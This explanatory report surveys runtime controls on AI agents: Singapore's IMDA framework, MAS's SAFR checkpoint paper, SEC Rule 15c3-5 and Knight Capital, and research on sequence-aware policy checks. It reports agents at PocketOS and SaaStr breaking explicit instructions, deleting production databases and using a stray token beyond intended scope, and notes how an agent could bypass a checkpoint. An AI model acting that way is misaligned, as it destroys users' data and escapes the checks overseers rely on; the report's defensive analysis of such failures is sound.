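But a narrower token might not have saved PocketOS's database. Railway's account, workspace and project tokens differ in how many of a customer's resources they can access. Abdelwahab does not describe one that can change web domains but cannot delete storage. If the web domains belonged to the production system, a token limited to that system might still have let the agent delete its database. Crane therefore also wants customers to be able to restrict tokens by type of command.

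A check on an agent's actions has to be outside the model. Lemkin told the agent to show every change first, but this check depended on the agent to carry it out. PocketOS had the same weakness, because the rule against destructive commands was part of the agent's written instructions. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing" and wants the service that receives a command to enforce the limits. For deletions, he suggests a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

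Confirmations have drawbacks that Crane does not discuss. Abdelwahab explains that many customers run automatic programs that rely on Railway's API to carry out each command at once. These programs would stall if every deletion waited for a text message, and people who receive dozens of requests a day tend to approve them without reading. Railway chose instead to delay deletions, so that a deletion appears to go through and the program continues, but the owner has two days to reverse it. This would not have stopped the agent's mistake, but PocketOS could have had its data back within minutes of noticing.

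The Binance theft is harder to judge because validation usually tests whether a tool does what its users want, and the tool may have done exactly that for the wrong user. After an employee downloaded a tampered program in June, Binance replaced the device and changed the credentials, but the attackers got in again through another engineer in September. A limit on how much money could leave Binance's wallets in a few minutes might have reduced the loss even after every earlier defence had failed, unless the attackers could also change the limit.

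### Why a model can pass its tests and still do this

Better models would help. The agents at SaaStr and PocketOS broke explicit instructions. Validators can test for this defect, for example by declaring a freeze and then giving the agent a reason to break it. Some faults are even easier to find. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns links that make one folder appear inside another. An agent that treats a junction as an ordinary folder can delete files elsewhere. A tester could put a junction in a practice folder and see what the agent does.

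However, much of the danger in these cases came from circumstances that model tests do not cover. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it should not have been possible and added, "We have evals for this." Railway continuously tests its own AI assistant, which prepares destructive changes for a user to review. But PocketOS was using another company's agent, which sent its command directly to the API. Tests of Railway's assistant could not show what another agent could do with a forgotten token in a customer's file.

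The same behaviour can be harmless in a test and disastrous in use because the agent's permissions differ. If a tester had given Opus 4.6 the same task with a token that worked only in staging, the agent might have tried the same deletion and received an error message, or removed a volume that nobody needed. It could still have passed if the tester checked only whether it eventually fixed the login problem.

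The circumstances can also change after the test. Lemkin's agent was allowed to change his database until he declared the freeze, which made the same commands forbidden. At PocketOS, the agent needed to know which environment the volume belonged to. Abdelwahab observes that an agent, unlike a person, often does not understand the difference between production and staging when the API treats them alike. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5, a successor to the model PocketOS used, made a similar mistake when it took a production database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

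In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, a security company that sells protection for AI systems, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Without knowing how many tasks agents completed safely, nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases or tell whether newer models cause damage less often.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the system that carries it out. At Railway, a deletion made on the website could be reversed, while the same deletion made through the API took effect immediately. No test of the model would have revealed this difference. In a hypothetical example, a company's agent performs 5,000 tasks a year and wrongly deletes a production database once in every 10,000. If the deletion cannot be reversed and rebuilding the data costs $200,000, the expected cost is 5,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000) × $200,000, or $100,000 a year.

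A new model that makes half as many mistakes would halve the expected cost to $50,000. If the company instead kept the old model and added a delay that saved the data in 95% of cases, the expected cost would fall to $5,000. To achieve the same through a better model alone, the company would need one that makes the mistake only once in 200,000 tasks. A validator would have to run about 600,000 independent test tasks without a wrong deletion to be 95% confident that the model was that reliable.

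A delay works well for deletions because the hosting company can keep a copy of the data in the meantime. It is less useful for payments that must arrive quickly, and useless once a cryptocurrency transfer has gone through, because the sender cannot reverse it. Binance had to rely on freezing the stolen money afterwards, and more than half of it could not be frozen.

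## Singapore's rules and safeguards for AI agents

Officials in Singapore want organisations to work out, before they let an AI agent start, whether they could reverse its actions. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media, has published a framework for AI agents in any kind of organisation. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, worked with banks and payment companies on a paper about checking each of an agent's actions just before it takes effect. MAS has also issued guidelines on AI risk for the whole financial sector. None of these documents is a law, and only the MAS guidelines set out what a supervisor expects.

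### IMDA's list of harms

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced IMDA's framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. It builds on a general AI framework from 2020, according to the ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA then took comments from more than 60 companies and published a new edition in May.

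The new edition, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), lists five kinds of harm from agents' actions. IMDA does not sort them into model-level, organisational and runtime risk, so the classification in the last column of the table is this report's judgement.

| Harm | Example | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | Booking a medical appointment on the wrong date | Model-level |
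| Unauthorised actions | Acting without an approval that company policy requires | Runtime |
| Biased or unfair actions | Favouring one group in hiring or in awarding grants | Model-level |
| Data breaches | Disclosing customer details without recognising them as sensitive | Depends on the cause |
| Disruption to connected systems | Deleting live code, or flooding another system with requests | Runtime |

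Bias has its own entry because an agent can treat people unfairly without making a mistake or exceeding its authority. IMDA made this point in a reply to a Financial Stability Board consultation, giving the example of hiring decisions skewed towards one group. Suppose a recruitment agent shortlists 30 of every 100 men who apply and 18 of every 100 equally qualified women. Each rejection may look reasonable, so checking actions one at a time would miss the disparity. Someone has to compare the totals as part of validation.

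IMDA considers most of the underlying risks familiar, since an agent is software built on a language model and inherits the weaknesses of both. But agents act quickly, and one mistake can lead to others. For example, an agent that invents an inventory figure may then order far too many goods.

Agents can also work against one another. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. The clothing retailer could run into this problem if it added a second agent, and testing each agent separately would not reveal it. IMDA also warns of "agent sprawl", in which an organisation deploys so many agents that nobody keeps track of them all.

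### Limits on what an agent can do

IMDA groups its advice under four "dimensions": assess and limit the risks in advance, make people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

Under the first, an organisation considers how likely an agent is to go wrong and how bad the result would be. Complex tasks, greater autonomy and contact with untrusted data make errors or attacks more likely. The impact is greater if the agent can see sensitive data, change records as well as read them, or take actions that are hard to reverse. IMDA adds that fixed, rule-based software suits some tasks better than an agent.

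The framework distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. An organisation can set the two independently. For instance, an agent that diagnoses software faults might search any file without asking but have no permission to change one. At PocketOS, the forgotten token enlarged the agent's action-space without anyone deciding that it should.

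IMDA also wants organisations to manage each agent's identity, so that they can control its access and trace its actions. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people operate through chat apps, IMDA recommends giving the agent its own credentials. If Kiro had had its own identity, Amazon could have given it a narrower role than the engineer's.

The technical controls include tests of whether an agent completes the whole task correctly, follows policy and uses its tools properly. For OpenClaw, IMDA suggests attempting forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions hold. It prefers that the surrounding system enforce human approval, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction, as Replit's agent did with the code freeze.

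IMDA recommends telling users clearly what an agent can do and which data it can access. It also wants employees to keep their basic skills, and links the loss of those skills to business continuity. The German bank's fallback, for example, would fail if its 40 loan officers had forgotten how to assess an application by hand.

### How Dayos sorted its IT requests

The new edition includes a case study from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work. Dayos replaced its own system for handling IT requests with an agent. The change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees.

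Before the launch, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad an error would be, whether the company could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers.

| Share of requests | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent proposes an action and the user confirms it |
| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections, updating lists of accounts | The agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it |
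| 10% | Changes to live software, security settings or permissions | People only |

Out of 1,000 requests, engineers would approve 300 fixes and people would handle another 100 without the agent. A designated reviewer audits a sample of the automated decisions afterwards. Dayos accepts this lighter check because it considers every first-tier action reversible.

That assumption is doubtful. If an impostor obtains a password reset, Dayos can change the password again, but it cannot recover whatever the impostor has already copied. Access requests carry the same danger. The user's confirmation gives no protection in either case, because the impostor is the one confirming.

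Sorting by type of request also works only if the agent does just what was requested. The routine task that PocketOS's agent was doing might well have been put in a low tier. Dayos would need to limit the agent's access to match each tier, so that an agent resetting a password could not change live software. The case study reports the money saved but gives no error rate, and Dayos sells the platform it built the agent on.

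### Where people approve actions

IMDA concedes that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". It describes four levels of human involvement, from closest to loosest. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as payments above a set amount, or after failures. At the fourth, the agent works without approval and someone may audit it afterwards. This is weaker oversight than having a human on the loop, because a later audit cannot stop an action before it happens.

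The framework recommends approval checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions. But approvers may stop paying attention out of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. This bias gets worse as agents improve. IMDA therefore wants organisations to audit the approvers too, for example by monitoring how often they overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. A supervisor who approves 300 refunds in an hour and rejects none has spent an average of 12 seconds on each and is probably not reading them.

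A supervisor who rarely overrules the agent may be reviewing its decisions carelessly, or the agent may be very good. The organisation could check for carelessness by inserting a few refund requests that the supervisor ought to reject.

### The runtime safeguards paper

MAS published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. It developed the paper with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. The paper proposes a checkpoint where software examines each action an agent decides to take before it is executed.

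Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework is for agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications, rather than those that only make recommendations.

The agent's proposal travels through the checkpoint in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a law firm's summary, describes four components that use the envelope:

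- Agent identity links the action to a registered agent and checks it against that agent's entry in the registry.
- The controls repository holds the institution's rules, which come from the law, company policy, the terms of its products and customers' instructions.
- The disposition engine compares the action with the relevant rules and chooses one of four outcomes: auto-execute, observe, escalate or deny.
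- The audit log records every decision in a form that people can add to but cannot secretly alter.

### One payment through the checkpoint

In a hypothetical example, a bank in Singapore offers its business customers an agent that pays their suppliers. One customer, a furniture importer, has authorised the agent to pay approved suppliers up to S$20,000 at a time. A factory in Penang sends an invoice for S$18,000.

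The agent reads the invoice and proposes the payment. Its envelope contains the amount, the factory's account number, the invoice's Friday due date, and references to the invoice, the purchase order and the warehouse's receipt for the goods. It also includes an "action trace", which the paper, as quoted by the software company Treblle, defines as "the tool calls made, data retrieved, and checks performed".

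The bank's software first checks the agent's identity. If the registry has no entry for this agent, the process stops, even if the invoice looks valid. Otherwise, the software retrieves the rules that apply, including the importer's S$20,000 limit, the law on sanctions and the bank's own policy on fraud. The disposition engine then compares the payment with these rules. The bank might set up the rules to produce the following outcomes.

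| Circumstances | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The payment meets every rule | Auto-execute | The money goes out |
| It meets every rule, but this is the first payment to the factory | Observe | The money goes out and the bank flags the payment for review |
| The factory's account number has changed since the last invoice | Escalate | The payment waits for a person |
| The factory is on a sanctions list | Deny | The bank makes no payment |

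The bank records every outcome in the audit log. If the importer later complains, an investigator can look up what the agent proposed and how the checkpoint dealt with it.

The third row costs the bank the most. Suppose its agents propose 20,000 payments a day and a person needs five minutes to review one. If the bank escalates 2% of them, the 400 reviews will take about 33 hours, or five people working seven-hour days. Escalating 10% would take 24 people, and reviewing every payment would take about 238. If cautious rules escalate more payments than the reviewers can handle, payments will be late or reviewers will approve them carelessly.

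### What the checkpoint could miss

This kind of checkpoint addresses the runtime question more directly than anything in DORA or the AI Act, but its value depends on the rules in the repository and the data it can access. To stop the retailer's double refund, for example, the software would have to check the current list of refunds immediately before payment, not just the evidence the agent collected earlier. Rajah & Tann Asia include "real-time validation" among the safeguards in the paper, but an institution would still have to write the rule that looks for an earlier refund.

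Likewise, the engine would stop a run of small refunds to one customer only if another rule capped the total per customer. Researchers have proposed more general ways to write rules about sequences of actions, but a daily cap would be enough here.

The checkpoint also relies on evidence that the agent has chosen. If a fraudster sends a convincing invoice for goods that the importer really ordered, the agent may put it in the envelope without detecting the fraud. The checkpoint could catch the fraud if its rule compares the account number with the bank's own records, but not if the rule only requires an invoice to be present.

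An agent might also bypass the checkpoint. If a bank's agent found a stray credential, as PocketOS's agent did, it could make a payment without submitting an envelope, unless the payment system refused every instruction that had not passed the checkpoint. Identity checks have a related weakness, because a registered agent's identity stays valid even if thieves take over the agent, much as the Binance thieves exploited an internal AI tool.

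Treblle argues that the paper assumes the data its mechanisms need will be available, such as which agent called which service and what each request contained. It also objects that the paper never mentions APIs, the connections through which agents send nearly all their instructions. Treblle sells software for managing APIs, so it benefits if banks agree. But its first objection is sound, because a bank that does not record its agents' requests cannot check whether an action trace is accurate.

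### The MAS guidelines on AI risk

MAS's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* are broader than the SAFR paper and carry more weight. MAS proposed them on 13 November 2025 and accepted comments until 31 January 2026. It issued them on 7 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), which cites MAS's statement. They take effect a year later and apply to all financial institutions and every form of AI.

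Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, explains that institutions can phase in the guidelines. They should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the first phase covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers life-cycle controls and capability.

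| Part | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board and senior managers set the appetite for AI risk, approve policies and make clear who is accountable | 7 October 2027 |
| Risk management systems | The institution finds out where it uses AI, keeps an inventory and judges how much each use matters | 7 October 2027 |
| Life-cycle controls | The institution manages data, fairness, transparency, explainability and suppliers in proportion to the risk | 7 October 2028 |
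| Capability | The institution has enough skilled people and suitable technology | 7 October 2028 |

The details of the last three parts come from summaries of the November 2025 proposal and its accompanying toolkit. RegTech Analyst's *MAS unveils new AI risk management guidelines* adds that MAS based the proposal partly on a 2024 review of how major banks used AI.

For the bank with the payment agent, oversight would mean that its directors decide which kinds of payment an agent may make without human involvement. The bank would then enter the agent in its inventory and probably rate it as highly material, because an error could send customers' money to the wrong account. Life-cycle controls would include testing the agent before launch and monitoring it afterwards. Capability would include having enough reviewers, whether the bank needs five or 24.

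The first two parts are mostly organisational, and the third contains most of what banks call model risk management. Neither the proposal nor the final guidelines has a separate part for runtime risk, so institutions must fit agents into the general structure for now. Tan reports that MAS plans to consult institutions in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful.

Expecting an inventory before the full set of controls makes sense, because an institution cannot control AI that it does not know it is using. But a bank could deploy an agent in late 2027 with a board policy and an inventory entry, and have another year before MAS expects the full set of controls. The guidelines at least cover the agent, unlike the US guidance on model risk.

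The guidelines also make institutions answerable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). DORA similarly makes institutions answerable for technology from outside suppliers.

MAS had already published an implementation toolkit in March 2026, developed with a consortium of banks, insurers and other companies. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, the toolkit's handbook has four sections that match the proposed guidelines, with case studies from the companies. The SAFR paper builds on this toolkit and concentrates on the moment when an agent acts. MAS has added runtime checks to its older approach without replacing any of it, and the guidelines it issued three months later call for controls over a model's whole life.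 The trade publication A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* is therefore misleading in presenting the paper as a shift away from "static model oversight".

### What is voluntary, and who follows it

IMDA's framework and the MAS toolkit are both advisory. The SAFR paper is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it does not anticipate future guidance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). PYMNTS therefore overstates the paper's status when it writes that MAS "is asking banks" to check agents before they act. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, did not commit to making SAFR mandatory when asked about the possibility.

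A financial institution does not commit an offence by departing from a MAS guideline, but MAS can take its conduct into account when judging how risky the institution is. The guidelines therefore give a bank a stronger reason to act than SAFR does, but a weaker one than DORA gives the German bank.

The guidelines have not taken effect, so there is no record of compliance with them yet. There is also little evidence on how SAFR works in practice. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) cites MAS's report that companies have applied the framework to payments and treasury operations, wealth management and client engagement. In wealth management the agents review documents and write assessments, and in client engagement they draft materials for staff. Both are closer to making recommendations than to acting alone, so only the payments work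 clearly tests the framework on the kind of agent it was written for. The reports do not include figures for how many payments the checkpoint stopped or how many of those it should have let through.

IMDA has more case studies, from companies including OCBC, Tencent, Google and Workday. They show that large organisations have tried parts of the framework, but not how many have done so. The ministry asked for examples of agents "responsibly deployed", so companies whose agents had caused damage, such as deleting a database, had little reason to submit one. A survey of deployers, or a count of incidents at companies with and without approval checkpoints, would be better evidence.

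In November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers not to give AI agents the login details of their financial accounts because safeguards were still too weak (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*). An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks to the bank like the customer, so the bank would not know to ask for an envelope, and the agent would have no entry in the bank's registry. MAS plans to develop a common "know your agent" protocol for customers' agents and financial institutions to exchange trusted information, including an agent's identity and authority.

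## Checking an agent's actions before they take effect

The checkpoint that MAS and its partners propose for AI agents has a precedent in share trading. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule". The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange, or give customers direct access to one, to check orders before they reach the market. Researchers now propose similar checks for agents, but an agent's action is harder to judge than a share order, partly because the action can depend on everything the agent did before.

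### Share orders and Knight Capital

*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they seem to duplicate earlier ones. The price and size limits can apply to single orders or to orders over a short period, so the rule covers simple sequences of orders. The broker must manage the financial controls itself, even if its customers send the orders. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

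Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders switched it on. The function no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders, and 212 customer orders became over 4 million trades. Knight's systems had emailed staff 97 error messages before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. They could see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit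 or compared the orders leaving the system with those that had entered it.

Most of these failures were organisational, and the unread emails resemble the clothing retailer's unread alerts. But a working limit applied just before orders reached the market would have contained the loss, whichever mistake came first. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

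The rule had applied to Knight for a year by then, so a legal duty to check orders did not ensure that the check existed. The duty does not ensure sensible limits either. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, still has a section on the rule in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FindKnowDo's summary, *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, lists unreasonable credit and capital limits among the report's findings.

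### When every step is allowed but the sequence is not

A broker can compare an order's price and size with a number. Kaptein and colleagues deal with actions that are acceptable or not depending on what the agent has already done. They write each rule as a function:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → probability of a violation, from 0 to 1

Here *A* is the agent's identity, *P* its path so far, *s*\* the proposed action and Σ the state of the organisation, such as which agents have read which confidential files. The same inputs must give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision.

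In an invented example, an investment bank's agent prepares a market report for an outside client. The bank rates the sensitivity of its data from 0 to 10. When an agent sends data outside the organisation, one of the paper's rules divides the highest sensitivity rating the agent has encountered by the maximum possible rating, which is 10 here.

| Step | Does the agent have permission? | Highest sensitivity so far | Score |
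|---|---|---|---|
| Read the client's contact details | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Read a file on a planned merger | Yes | 8 | 0 |
| Fetch public share prices | Yes | 8 | 0 |
| Email the report to the client | Yes | 8 | 0.8 |

If the agent had not opened the merger file, the email would have scored only 0.2. Ordinary access control cannot distinguish the two cases, because it depends only on the agent's identity and the type of action, and the agent needs permission both to read files and to send email. A written instruction would not reliably prevent a leak either, as Lemkin's code freeze showed. However, the rule does not check the report's contents, so it would give the same score to a report that never mentions the merger.

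Some violations involve more than one agent. For example, banks have to keep confidential information about deals away from their traders. If a bank's advisory agent reads a merger file and then asks a trading agent for an analysis, each may stay within its permissions. Only a record shared across agents would show that confidential information may have reached the trading agent.

The software combines the scores from all the rules into a single score, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − π) for each rule, where π is that rule's score. If one rule gives an email a score of 0.8 and a second rule, which limits the length of a task, gives it 0.1, the combined score is 1 − (0.2 × 0.9), or 0.82. The organisation decides which scores let an action pass, which pause it (for example, to ask for a person's approval) and which end the task.

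Kaptein and colleagues want an organisation to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of rule-breaking tasks within a "risk budget". If staying within the budget were the only aim, the best policy would be to block everything. But their formula for the budget counts only the score at a task's last step. If the bank let the email through and the agent then filed a copy of the report internally, the last step would score 0 under the rule on outside data, and the email would not count towards the budget. Adding up the risk of every action that went ahead would be safer.

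The paper presents a design and reports no experiments. Kyvvu, a company where all three authors work, is developing a product based on it.

*MI9* includes a test of rules about sequences of actions. Its authors are mostly model risk staff at Barclays, writing in a personal capacity. In one of their examples, an agent researches a market, consults a client, assesses the risk and executes a trade. Each step complies with the rules on its own, but the agent has skipped the independent approval that the bank requires after the risk assessment. The software tracks the agent's progress through the required sequence and reacts if the agent skips a step.

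*MI9* tested its system on 1,033 invented scenarios. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results. The system detected 99.8% of the violations, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two combinations of existing tools. Those tools did not receive information about the agents' goals and plans, which probably explains part of the difference. The system blocked only 58% of attempted violations as they happened, and this figure matters more for prevention. *MI9* acknowledges that the system still needs to be validated on live agents, whose behaviour is more complex.

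One of the paper's rules gives a manager 60 seconds to approve a bank transfer after the agent requests it. Unless the software holds the transfer for that minute, the rule detects a missing approval only after the money has gone, so it cannot prevent the transfer.

### How small error rates add up

The arithmetic that Nagaraj and Lee apply to harmful steps also applies to errors. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of completing 50 steps without an error. Over 1,000 steps, the chance falls to about one in 23,000, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen tasks of thousands of steps. To complete 50 steps without an error 99% of the time, the agent would have to get each step right 99.98% of the time, or about one error in 5,000 steps.

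This calculation is only an illustration. Real errors are not independent, because an agent that misreads a document may get every later step wrong, or may notice the mistake and correct it. Many errors also do no harm.

If a check before each step caught nine out of ten errors and the agent then corrected them, the error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1% a step, and about 95% of 50-step tasks would be free of errors. But false alarms also add up over many steps. A check that wrongly stopped 1% of correct steps would interrupt about 40% of 50-step tasks at least once, even if the agent never made a mistake.

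### Approvals that go out of date

Checking each step can still fail if the check relies on an outdated approval. The insurer's agent was right to approve a payout of $4,800, but the estimate rose to $7,200 before the money went out. To deal with this, Bhadane and colleagues distinguish an approval, the recorded decision, from an "allowance", the software's permission to act on it.

When the agent approves the payout, the software records the facts, the version of the rules and the authority behind the decision. If any of these changes, the allowance lapses for good, even if the old value returns. Unrelated events do not affect it. Immediately before payment, the software checks that the allowance is still current, and it adds no new events to the record between this check and the payment. The new estimate would cancel the allowance, and the software would then evaluate the case again. Because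 $7,200 requires senior review, it would hold the payment and send the case to a reviewer. In *CAVA*, similarly, an approval covers one specific action and lapses if the target, actor or policy changes.

Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler check could also have caught the change by comparing the current amount with the $5,000 limit just before payment. Their case of the property insured for $8.2 million is a better argument for keeping the history. A senior underwriter reviews three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines and approves the policy. Before the agent issues it, an inspector reports a fourth exception. A check that looked only for a senior underwriter's approval would find one and let the agent proceed. The proposed software would stop the agent because the approval covered only the first three exceptions.

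The researchers tested the design on 42 cases they wrote themselves, 27 with failures and 15 without. They used scripted events instead of a live agent, and compared their software with a version that checks each action only once.

| Result | Checked once | Checked again before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful effects, from 23 actions that should not have gone ahead | 15 | 1 |
| Cases sent to a person, out of 43 proposed actions | 5 | 14 |

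In the one remaining harmful case, the facts changed after the software released the action but before the action was complete, so the software could only arrange compensation. The software also held up one of the 15 clean cases unnecessarily because the amount had changed, although it was still within the same limit.

The comparison is weak evidence of how much better the design would be than other safeguards, because the researchers deliberately compared it with a system that could not recheck anything. In a smaller but more informative test of five cases, they added 10 to 20 irrelevant events after an approval. A version of the software that reacted to every change cancelled five valid approvals, while the version that tracked only relevant facts cancelled none. But the researchers had specified which facts were relevant, and an insurer that forgot one would let some outdated approvals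 through.

The software also has to learn about each change in time, such as the call centre's refund in the clothing retailer's case.

### Approving reusable parts of a bank's agents

Designing and testing such controls separately for each agent would be slow for a bank with hundreds of them. *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks validate "capabilities" and reuse them. A capability is a component that can carry out a limited set of actions, with defined permissions, constraints and evidence that it works. For example, a bank could use the same capability to retrieve documents from approved sources when checking customers' identities and when assessing loans.

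The business unit would remain responsible for each use, while the independent risk function would maintain the catalogue of capabilities and the standards for testing them. A new use would inherit the existing validation by default. The bank would review that validation if the new use gave the agent more autonomy or stronger permissions, could cause more harm, exposed the agent to more outside input, or made mistakes harder to reverse. The same factors determine which of four increasingly strict tiers of controls applies. The lowest tier covers assistants that only draft or summarise, and the highest covers agents that can take irreversible actions alone.

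The paper's main example is an agent that drafts a credit memo about a company applying for a loan:

1. The agent retrieves the company's accounts. Software rejects any that are older than the bank's limit of 18 months.
2. A calculator program recomputes the financial ratios. If the agent counted earnings twice and reported a ratio of 2.82 instead of 1.82, the program sends the case to a person.
3. The agent drafts the memo, but only if verified evidence supports every claim.
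4. A person approves the memo, and the system records this. A remark in the conversation that someone has approved it verbally does not count.
5. The agent releases the memo. The software contains no route from drafting to release that avoids the approval.

The second step checks whether the output is right, a model-level question, while the agent is working. This is possible because a ratio has only one correct value, but there is no such test for whether the company is a good borrower.

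Szpruch and colleagues write that the design "eliminates entire classes of failures", which is plausible for failures that a definite rule can detect. It is easy to check the age of the accounts, but much harder to check whether the evidence supports every sentence in a memo. They reject the common solution of asking another language model to judge, at least as the main control for important decisions, arguing that such a judge tends to accept fluent but wrong text. They want structured reasoning and fixed numerical checks instead, but a bank would first have to turn the memo's claims into a form that such checks can process.

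A smaller flaw is that the example uses one yes-or-no value, "verified", for both the checked ratios and the recorded approval. A bank should use two separate values, because with only one, the order of the steps would be all that kept an unapproved memo from going out.

The authors present a design with illustrations but report no test of it. Model risk managers at banks including HSBC, US Bank and Commerzbank reviewed earlier drafts, which suggests that banks take the problem seriously but not that the solution works. A companion website, *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI*, has an interactive demonstration.

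Szpruch and colleagues concede that capabilities that each passed their own tests may still behave unexpectedly in combination. They also warn that a risk function that sets overly detailed standards could become a designer of the systems it is supposed to challenge. The bank would then lose some of the independence that makes validation useful.

### Rules that nobody wrote

All these proposals depend on people writing suitable rules in advance. Bhadane and colleagues accept that their software cannot enforce a rule that nobody has encoded. If the investment bank had not thought to limit outside emails after an agent reads a merger file, the software would have let the report go out.

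Kaptein and colleagues reply that most useful rules are simple checks, such as whether an approval has occurred or a task has exceeded a limit. They suggest a library of templates, so that compliance officers can choose a rule and fill in its settings without programming. This makes rules easier to write but does not help anyone foresee which rules they will need.

For the most dangerous agents, Szpruch and colleagues suggest the better approach of refusing every action that the bank has not explicitly permitted. The bank would then discover a missing rule when a legitimate action is blocked, rather than when a harmful one succeeds. However, this makes the agent less useful for unfamiliar tasks, which are often the reason for using an agent instead of ordinary software.

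### Scores that are not yet probabilities

The framework of Kaptein and colleagues treats a rule's score as a probability. If a rule gives 1,000 actions a score of 0.7, about 700 should turn out to be violations. Nobody has shown that their rules' scores are calibrated in this way. In Kyvvu's product, the scores indicate only how serious a concern is, and Kaptein and colleagues call calibration "the central open problem". Until they solve it, a risk officer cannot interpret the risk budget as an expected number of violations.

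The formula for combining scores adds to the problem. Ten rules that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, which might be enough to block an action that no single rule scores as a likely violation. The formula also treats the rules as independent. If all ten respond to the same fact, the true probability of a violation could still be 0.1.

The authors reply that organisations can calibrate the scores once people have marked the violations in enough records of agents' work. Such records have begun to appear. The evaluation in *VIGIL* (2026) uses labelled runs of real agents, drawn partly from a benchmark with more than 4,000 recorded runs. But these are benchmark tasks, and a bank would still need records of its own agents breaking its own rules.

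The problem hardly arises for many rules. Six of the eight examples that Kaptein and colleagues give have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the required approval is on file. A bank could start with these rules and use graduated scores only to decide which cases a person should look at.

### Delays and wrongly blocked actions

Checking an action usually takes little computing time. In a very small test, the simple rules in *AgentWall* (2026) took an average of 0.2 milliseconds per decision. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), the median delay was 38 milliseconds with simple access rules and 71 milliseconds with a richer set of checks. Over 50 steps, the richer checks would add less than four seconds in total. Kaptein and colleagues expect the language model to account for most of an agent's running time. They also propose a single check, at the start of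 a task, for rules that concern only the agent's identity.

Blocking legitimate actions is a bigger drawback. In the same comparison, the richer checks intervened in 94.8% of unsafe events, but wrong interventions doubled from 2.1% to 4.2%, and the share of tasks that agents completed fell from 90.7% to 86.9%. Whether the added safety justifies these errors depends on the task. A bank might accept them for an agent that makes payments but not for one that searches public documents.

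Organisations can choose how strict a check is, but they cannot avoid the trade-off between blocking adversarial requests and allowing legitimate ones. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) reports results for a policy check working alone on 1,093 adversarial requests and 555 legitimate ones. Lowering the risk threshold makes the check stricter.

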